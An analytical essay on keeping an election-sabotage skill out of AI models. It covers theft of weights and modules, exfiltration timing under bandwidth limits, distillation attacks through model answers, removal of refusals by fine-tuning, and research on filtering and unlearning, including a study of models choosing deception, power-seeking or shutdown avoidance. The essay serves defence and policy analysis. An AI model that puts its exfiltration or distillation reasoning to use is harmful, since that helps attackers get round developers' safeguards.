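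This would be very convenient, because a developer could treat a finished model instead of planning the modules before pretraining. But the finished model has already learnt the dangerous material throughout its shared weights, as have models that are later put through unlearning. Before publishing the reduced model, a developer would therefore want to know how much training it needs to recover the knowledge.

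## What if the held-back specialist or module gets out as well?

Keeping the election skill in a specialist model or a module protects it from theft only if the developer also stores and runs it on different computers from the general model. Otherwise, a thief who reaches one can probably reach both. Even with separate computers, a customer may be able to copy much of the skill from the specialist's answers.

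### Four thefts

**If only the general model is stolen**, the thief is in the same position as someone who downloads an open release. He still has to teach the model adversarial reasoning, and the experiments on filtered data and removable modules indicate roughly how much work that takes. The developer has lost an expensive product but hasn't given away a plan for sabotaging a vote.

A thief who takes the specialist has the whole skill and needs no further training. There may not even be refusals to remove, because a developer has little reason to train the specialist to refuse the one subject it exists to discuss.

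**The base model and the adapter get out together.** This is as bad as losing the specialist, and a developer can easily make it possible by accident. A service that attaches the adapter for one customer and detaches it for the next must keep both files where the same server can reach them, so a thief can take both in one break-in. The adapter is useless without the base model, which protects the developer as long as the base model is also secret. Once the developer has published the base model, a thief only has to steal the adapter.

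**A thief takes the sensitive training data.** An adapter fits one version of one model, so it loses value as that model ages, but a thief can use the stolen documents to train whichever open model is best at the time. The thief also avoids finding or writing training material, which is probably the largest part of the work of attacking a filtered model. The developer can replace a stolen model with a better one, but if the new model's weights get out, the thief can train it on the same documents.

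Intruders can take data and weights in the same break-in. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, noticed on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. At first it found no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 24 October, attackers got into its development machines through a breach at an outside cloud provider. By 10 November the company had confirmed that intruders had reached some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that the second attack involved tens of thousands of files. A developer that rents machines for its election specialist depends on the security of the provider and the provider's suppliers.

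### How long the copying takes

One defence against theft is to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A file of $N$ weights at $b$ bytes each takes

$$T=\frac{bN}{C}$$

days to copy if a thief can send out $C$ bytes a day without anyone noticing. At two bytes per weight, one of Roland and colleagues' modules takes up 98 megabytes and their 800-million-weight model 1.6 gigabytes, so the module leaves about 16 times as fast.

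Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public service sends out ten million 4-kilobyte answers a day, or 40 gigabytes. A thief who adds 1 gigabyte in a day raises that day's traffic by 2.5%, which might be mistaken for a normal increase in use.

| File | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| Module with 49.2 million weights | 98 megabytes | 2.4 hours |
| Model with 800 million weights | 1.6 gigabytes | 1.6 days |
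| Module with 6% of a trillion weights | 120 gigabytes | 4 months |
| Model with a trillion weights | 2,000 gigabytes | 5.5 years |

At the largest scale, the limit gives the developer years to notice a theft of the general model but only months to notice a theft of the module. The thief can shorten both times by storing the weights less precisely before sending them. At half a byte per weight, the trillion-weight model would take about 16 months to send and its module one month. The module might also be much smaller than 6% of the model, because nobody knows how many weights a skill like election sabotage requires. A module with a billion weights would take two days to send, even without reducing their precision.

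The training data may be even smaller than the module. Roland and colleagues used about 40 million tokens to teach each subject, or roughly 160 megabytes of text at four characters per token. Ordinary compression might reduce that to 50 megabytes, half the size of the module.

These figures assume that the module has the same limit on outgoing data as the public service. A server used only by election offices might send out 1,000 answers a day, or 4 megabytes, so the developer could cap its output at 10 megabytes a day. At that rate, the 98-megabyte module would take ten days to copy and the 120-gigabyte one almost 33 years. The smaller module is easy to steal mainly when it shares a busy connection, which is a good reason to run it on a separate server.

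Limits on network traffic don't stop an employee from copying the file onto a portable drive, though. A pocket-sized drive can hold the whole trillion-weight model, so the module's small size makes little difference when the thief has physical access.

### Keeping the part offline

A developer can more easily restrict access to a module that few customers use than to a general model that serves the public from many data centres. Customers might need the election module for only a few months before a vote. The developer could keep it on an offline drive in a safe for the rest of the year.

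Fewer people would need access as well. If each person with access has a chance $p$ of leaking the file in a given year, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ people does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With an invented $p$ of 1 in 1,000, the risk is 39% for 500 people and 0.5% for five. Real employees aren't independent, since a spy who recruits one may recruit others, but having fewer people still helps a great deal.

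Running the module separately from the general model costs more than just storing it separately. A GRAM module works alongside the general model at every layer, so placing the two in different buildings would mean sending activations back and forth many times for each token. In practice, the developer has to keep a second copy of the general model with the module. For the trillion-weight election model and a module 6% of its size, that takes 27 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Running them around the clock would cost about $710,000 a year at the earlier invented rent of $3 per chip per hour. The developer could save money by switching them on only in election season.

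A machine with no connection can't serve a county over the internet. Staff would have to visit it or have someone carry questions in and answers out. A compromise is a connection that passes only short text messages, with a strict daily limit, though any connection gives a hacker a starting point for an attack.

Dividing access in this way is called compartmentalisation. RAND makes it the central principle of its 2026 report on research insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. As an organisation moves to higher security levels, it divides its information, staff and systems more strictly, so that fewer devices hold each insight and fewer people know all of it. Insights are compact and, unlike weights, can leak in a conversation or from a visible screen.

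The developer can lock up a module like any other weights, and nobody will give it away in conversation. But a module can be small enough to get out through a gap far too narrow for a large model. RAND also points out that a company may reasonably protect some assets more strictly than others, for example its weights more than its insights. By the same reasoning, a developer could protect the election module more strictly than the general model and accept the inconvenience to the small team that works on it.

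### How secure developers are now

RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels for weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop opportunistic professional hackers. Level 3 adds organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

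The Financial Times reported in December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. Reuters couldn't verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) includes replies from both companies. Anthropic said that stopping advanced state-backed attackers requires more investment and cooperation with governments, and OpenAI said that it uses multiple layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported there.

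Anthropic's own statements are consistent with security "just below" RAND's level 3, which covers insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, says that Anthropic designed its current protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown methods of attack, and Anthropic says that no leading developer's protections do.

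The company lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, a rule that only approved programs may run, and a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts. The public version of the report withholds caveats about six of the ten and doesn't identify which six, so outsiders can't tell how strict the limits on outgoing data are.

Anthropic recommends more than this for the whole industry. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's policy calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's level 4. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development.

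A company might isolate one specialist much sooner than it could isolate everything. Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, largely to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", though it put little of its effort into the matching physical security. An election specialist would need a few machines and a small team, whereas those prototypes cover the daily work of a large company. Anthropic also warns in the roadmap that it can't promise a specific level of protection against future attackers.

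### Known thefts

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, Alper reported for Reuters around 1 October 2026 in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, had just written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking each for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get at its weights, and for details of its defences. The companies didn't immediately comment.

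Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, but that is weak evidence that weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A state that stole a model would have good reason to use it quietly, and a company may prefer not to announce the loss. The small number of known thefts is better evidence that ordinary criminals rarely steal weights, because they would be more likely to reveal a theft by selling the model or posting it online.

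### Copying the skill through its answers

An outsider can also copy a specialist's skill without taking its weights, by collecting the hosted model's answers and fine-tuning his own model on them. Lee and colleagues used the same technique, distillation, to build a model that lacked a skill. Anthropic, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it a distillation attack when it involves "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" and gets around controls such as regional restrictions.

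An outside customer usually sees only the text, not the teacher's probabilities, so he learns less from each answer and needs more of them. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier can get and how much computing power he has. It describes written reasoning, the steps a model works through before answering, as a prime target. Copiers may ask for those steps directly, or ask a model to criticise other reasoning or explain how it grades an answer. The student can pick up the skill while learning little or none of the teacher's safety training, because the copier chooses which answers to collect.

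This would be especially useful to someone who has downloaded the filtered general model and lacks only good training examples. In the earlier invented comparison, writing the 100,000 examples by hand would take over four years. At 1,000 tokens each, the specialist could generate them for under $500 at the running cost RAND cites, or under $5,000 if the developer charged ten times as much.

**A careless copier would make enough requests to be noticed.** Anthropic's definition of a successful attack, as ai.rud.is reports it, requires roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement in the student model on coding, hacking or biology tests. An election office that asks 20 questions every working day would need two years to collect 10,000 answers, and 20 years to collect 100,000. An account that collected that many in a week would be easy to spot among a few hundred vetted customers,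 but much harder among a public chatbot's millions of users. The copier could spread his requests over many accounts, but for the election specialist he would have to steal or falsify an approved identity for each one.

Developers can also make each answer less useful as training material. Anthropic shows customers summaries of its models' reasoning, and a smaller model also shortens and rewrites many of the remarks Fable 5 makes between tool uses. When Anthropic fine-tuned other models on the resulting transcripts, those models gained clearly less skill in coding and hacking than before, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defence as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around it. Reasoning can also leak in other ways. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move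 reasoning between models and might have made copying cheaper.

Hiding the reasoning would probably help less with the election specialist. A clerk who receives a list of weak polling places needs to know why each one is weak and how the remedy works, so a good answer contains much of the reasoning that someone trying to copy the specialist wants.

American companies say distillation is already happening on a large scale. Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models in its September 2026 threat report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. OpenAI has made similar complaints, Alper reports. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. These claims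 come from companies that compete with the Chinese laboratories and from politicians who want to restrict Chinese models, so the scale of the copying is uncertain to outsiders. The allegations also concern general ability, and don't show that anyone has copied a restricted specialist.

People have reached a restricted model without permission. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release. Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic closed the route within hours of learning about it and says nobody accessed the weights. Thezvi thinks biological misuse is unlikely and would worry most about distillation.

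Anthropic expects that as it makes distillation through its service harder, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison. The developer of an election specialist would therefore need to protect both the service and the stored weights.

Holding the specialist back can't protect the answers it has already delivered. Each county will keep its threat assessment on its own computers, probably with weaker security than the developer's. Someone who broke into enough of those computers could collect expert examples for training a model without sending the specialist a request.

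## Do results about dangerous knowledge carry over to adversarial reasoning?

Results about dangerous knowledge probably carry over only in part. The best confinement results come from subjects such as virology and medicine, where a model needs particular facts and a developer can find most of the documents that contain them. Working out how to disrupt an election also takes planning, a sense of how people will react, and an understanding of how elections run. Outside computer security, nobody seems to have published a test that removes adversarial reasoning from a model and measures what is left, so the evidence has to come from experiments on arithmetic, toxic language, a model's inclination to misbehave, and persuasion.

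The argument for doubt runs as follows:

1. The strongest results concern facts in identifiable documents.
2. Adversarial reasoning draws mostly on general abilities, which a model picks up from text of every kind.
3. A useful general model needs those abilities, so the developer can't leave them out.
4. Leaving out material about attacks therefore leaves most of the skill in place.

### What goes into an election plan

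Suppose the election office asks its model for the weak points of a county's polling places. A good answer has three ingredients.

| Ingredient | Can the developer withhold it? | What a capable model could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning, such as planning and predicting how staff and voters will react | Not without ruining the model for other work | Very little |
| Facts about procedures, such as deadlines, staffing rules and backup arrangements | Partly, but counties publish many of them and their staff need help with them | Use whatever the user puts in the prompt |
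| Records of past attacks, such as investigations and court documents | Yes, if a filter can find them | Infer many weak points from the procedures, but not which methods have worked before |

Only the records of past sabotage are a natural target for a filter. A model that learns from the prompt that one van delivers the ballots for twelve polling places can see that the van is a weak point without those records. They would help more with weaknesses that nobody would guess from a manual.

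Whether the fourth step holds depends on how much the records help. In an invented example, experts have marked 50 weak points in a practice election, and the office's full model finds 40 of them. If a model trained without the records finds 34, the filter has removed 15% of the skill and the developer has gained little. If it finds only 10, the filter has removed 75%.

### Tracing facts and methods to their sources

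In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents that influenced a model's answers. They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, using a sample of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics problems.

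Retraining a model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect of a document $x$ on an answer with an influence function:

$$\mathcal{I}(x)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x)$$

Here $f$ measures the probability the model assigns to its answer, $L(x)$ is the training loss on the document, and the two $\nabla$ terms are their gradients. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. A document scores highly if training on it makes the answer more probable.

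The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, although the two models answered partly different questions. For the mathematics problems, they almost never included the answer, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one problem about the slope of a line tended to influence other slope problems too, and each document mattered less than it did for facts. The models seem to have learnt a method from many documents that demonstrate it.

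Those findings support the first two steps of the argument. A filter can remove a fact by catching the relatively few documents that state it, but a model can still learn a method after the filter removes many of the documents that teach it. However, the mathematics was very simple, and the findings don't cover planning or anything similar.

A skill can still be separable if its examples are easy to recognise. In Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments, small models lost multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. The developers could sort the training problems by operation. A sentence that teaches a reader to think like a saboteur has no comparable marker, and it might come from a detective novel, an insurance manual or a history of a siege. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that filtering depends on finding almost all the data that produces a capability, and that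 tracing capabilities to data is still an open research problem.

### Filtering out a behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues successfully used a filter to keep biology out of a model, but they suspect that filtering can't durably prevent propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with a harmful request. They distinguish these from knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. A model can acquire a propensity from almost anything, because a propensity requires no precise information.

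Some researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack through prompts than unfiltered ones. They suggested that a model may have to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked two of these models, each with 1.7 billion weights and already trained to follow instructions. One had been pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned each model for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, and separately put examples of compliance in the prompt. GPT-4o graded the answers to 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average, and it was much more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Circuit-breaking, which had been the weaker defence against fine-tuning in biology, worked well here.

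Adversarial reasoning has features of both knowledge and a propensity. Like knowledge, it is useless if it is wrong, so a model with the propensity but not the skill can't plan anything. Like a propensity, it can develop from text on almost any subject. The toxicity result is therefore a reason for caution more than a prediction, and it came from very small models.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used filtering to study a different propensity, testing whether a model behaves badly partly because it has read so much about AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one model, they removed most text about AI, replacing 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two others trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

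In the test, each model chose between two actions in situations involving deception, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles, but not in those drawn from textbooks.

| Training data | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
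| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but the model still made more than half as many bad choices as before. Adding examples of well-behaved AI worked far better, and the benefit lasted through later training. With a system prompt encouraging good behaviour, the model trained on those examples made bad choices 9% of the time after the later training, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

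That remedy would not remove a skill. Training a model on thousands of stories in which an AI declines to sabotage an election might make it less willing to help with sabotage, but it would still be just as capable of helping, and an attacker could train the reluctance away like any other refusal.

### Persuasion without special training

Persuasion is closer to adversarial reasoning because it is a skill that depends on understanding other people. It is also a direct concern for elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading general models with human experts. British participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

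The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid research. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the models beat the debaters by another 4.6 points. In a separate test, the models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. The models needed only a prompt telling them to persuade by providing information, not training in persuasion.

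It is hard to say what a developer would have had to filter out to prevent this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments with 76,977 participants, in which fine-tuning two open models on a selection from 9,000 highly persuasive conversations produced no significant gain in persuasiveness. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that removing such examples would also do little. By contrast, a tenfold increase in pretraining computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Prompts based on established persuasion techniques, such as reframing an issue in moral terms, sometimes did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

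Facts mattered a great deal in both sets of experiments. The most effective prompt in 2025 told the models to supply information, and each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In 2026, a model limited to messages of about 50 words, sent at a human pace, only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. But the facts concerned immigration, health and other public issues, and a general model should know them. A filter broad enough to remove them would make the model useless for explaining the news.

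### Damage to reasoning

A developer could try to remove the general abilities themselves, or at least the part of them that serves attackers, but attempts to remove much narrower things have already damaged reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) tested existing unlearning methods on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One method, NPO, reduced accuracy to zero on every reasoning benchmark. Another, RMU, appeared to work when judged only by the final answers to the WMDP weapons questions, but the written reasoning still contained clues to the correct answers.

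*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar damage in models that handle images as well as text. Every unlearning method that changed the weights lowered general reasoning in every part of the test, although none of them targeted reasoning. A method designed for reasoning models erased the sensitive information from the models' written reasoning, but the models often repeated words such as "wait".

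The closest thing to a direct attempt at removing skills is the work of Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*. They tried to take away mathematics, Python programming or one of seven languages while leaving the others. Some neurons that responded strongly to programming terms also responded to numbers, so deleting them would harm more than one skill. Their best method therefore deletes nothing. It records the model's activations on, say, mathematics problems and draws a box around them,

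$$\{\mu\pm\alpha\sigma\},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the spread of each activation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the box. If a new question produces activations inside the box, the program stops and prints an error message. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box with $\alpha$ between 15 and 20 held nearly all the mathematics problems and none of the programming ones. In most tests, the method reduced the score on the unwanted skill by more than 80% and other scores by less than 10%.

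The model can still do the mathematics, so someone with the weights only has to run it without the check. The method also relies on the two kinds of question looking different inside the model. An election official and a saboteur can ask for the weak points of the same polling place in the same words, so no box can contain only one of the two questions.

Roland and colleagues, who built the removable modules, write that when an unwanted skill overlaps substantially with a wanted one, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". Siddiqui and colleagues discuss the similar objection that knowledge in large models is too interconnected for anyone to remove a hazardous capability without harming general reasoning. They call this objection the futility of removal.

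Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to impose hard limits that apply in every context, for example on detailed guidance for making a human pathogen more lethal. That example avoids part of the overlap because almost nobody should get such guidance, whereas a county should get a list of the weaknesses in its own election.

### The case for separation

Filtering may work better for expert methods than for general planning. Ruis and colleagues found that methods have recognisable sources too. For most of the slope problems, documents explaining how to calculate a slope were repeatedly among the 100 most influential of the 5 million. School mathematics is common online, but detailed accounts of how people have sabotaged elections must be much rarer. If expert tactics appear mainly in a few thousand investigations, court files and case studies, a filter has a realistic chance of catching most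 of them.

Larger models might also make separation easier. Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model mostly learns general features of language from a specialised text, while a larger one learns more that is specific to the subject. A developer can withhold the subject-specific knowledge, but a larger model is also better at working things out from general knowledge.

Another argument is that sabotage, unlike persuasion, depends on accurate facts. In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a persuader can evidently succeed with false information. But a sabotage plan that assumes the wrong number of staff or overlooks a spare generator can fail. Many such details are specific to a county and may not be in any training data, so a saboteur would have to find them himself.

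The county office can keep its staffing plan and the location of its spare equipment private, which protects it from saboteurs whether or not they use a model. But once the saboteur has those details, he can put them in the prompt, where a filtered model can use them, as O'Brien and colleagues' tests with biology papers showed. Filtering would probably make the most difference to someone who knows little about elections and can't tell a sound plan from one that only seems plausible. An experienced organiser could supply the missing tactics from memory.

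The evidence suggests that a developer can withhold a library of expert cases, and that this is worth doing if the library contains methods a capable model wouldn't think of. The evidence gives much less reason to expect that a strong general model will be poor at adversarial reasoning without the library.

### What a direct test would take

A developer could settle much of this by comparing two models that differ only in whether they trained on records of attacks. Both would get the same practice elections and the same procedures in the prompt, and experts would count the weak points each model found without knowing which model wrote which answer. The developer could then fine-tune the model trained without those records until it caught up, and measure how much fine-tuning that took.

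Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 chip-hours, so a pair would cost about $120,000 at the invented rent of $3 an hour used earlier. The main obstacle is that models of this size may be too weak to plan anything. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until they could answer half of the public biology questions, and didn't try to make them competitive with other open models. If both election models found three weak points out of 50, we would learn nothing about a leading model. A convincing test needs two models that can do the task well, and training those from scratch would cost far more.

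### Attackers who use another model

All of this assumes that the attacker wants the developer's model. He may prefer one that already has the skill and needs only its refusals removed. If $C_{\text{confined}}$ is the cost of restoring the skill to the confined model and $C_{\text{other}}$ is the cost of getting equally good help elsewhere, what he pays is

$$C=\min(C_{\text{confined}},\,C_{\text{other}}).$$

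Suppose restoring the election skill takes $20,000 worth of training documents, but an attacker can unlock an equally capable open model for $20. The confinement then adds nothing to the attacker's costs, and neither doubling the price of the documents nor improving the filter would change that.

The value of confinement therefore depends on how far the confined model is ahead of the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, based partly on 2024 estimates, that open models tended to lag six to twelve months behind closed ones. That figure is for general ability and the gap may have changed since, so the lag in adversarial reasoning could be shorter or longer. If it were the same, a developer who keeps the election skill out of a leading model might delay a saboteur by six to twelve months, which would cover one election but not the next.

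Extra work on a weaker model can shorten the lag for a particular skill. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, which fits on a laptop, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and leading closed model. No filter had touched this skill. The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so an attacker without similar resources couldn't easily copy the method.

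A developer gains little from confining a skill if its open release is no better than existing open models that already have that skill, unless the developers of those models also confine it in later versions. Confinement is worth more for a model that plans better than anything attackers can download, whether the developer is about to publish it or wants to limit the damage from a theft. Even then, an attacker might use an ordinary open model to supply past cases and the stronger model to reason about them. A developer deciding whether to pay for filtering should test that combination, because an attacker can try it with almost no effort.
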